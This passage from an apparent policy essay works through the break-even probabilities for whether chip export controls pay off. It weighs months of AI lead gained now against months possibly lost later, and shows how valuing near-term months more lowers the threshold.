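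With a gain of two months now and a loss of one month later, the chance has to be above 33 percent. With a later loss of seven months, as in the worst row of the example at the start, it has to be above 78 percent. So two people who agree on when decisive AI will arrive can still disagree about the controls if they disagree about how much the controls have helped Chinese suppliers. Those who expect superintelligence would also reject the assumption that all months are worth the same. If a month now is worth ten times as much as a month later, the chance has to be above only 26 percent, even with a seven-month loss.
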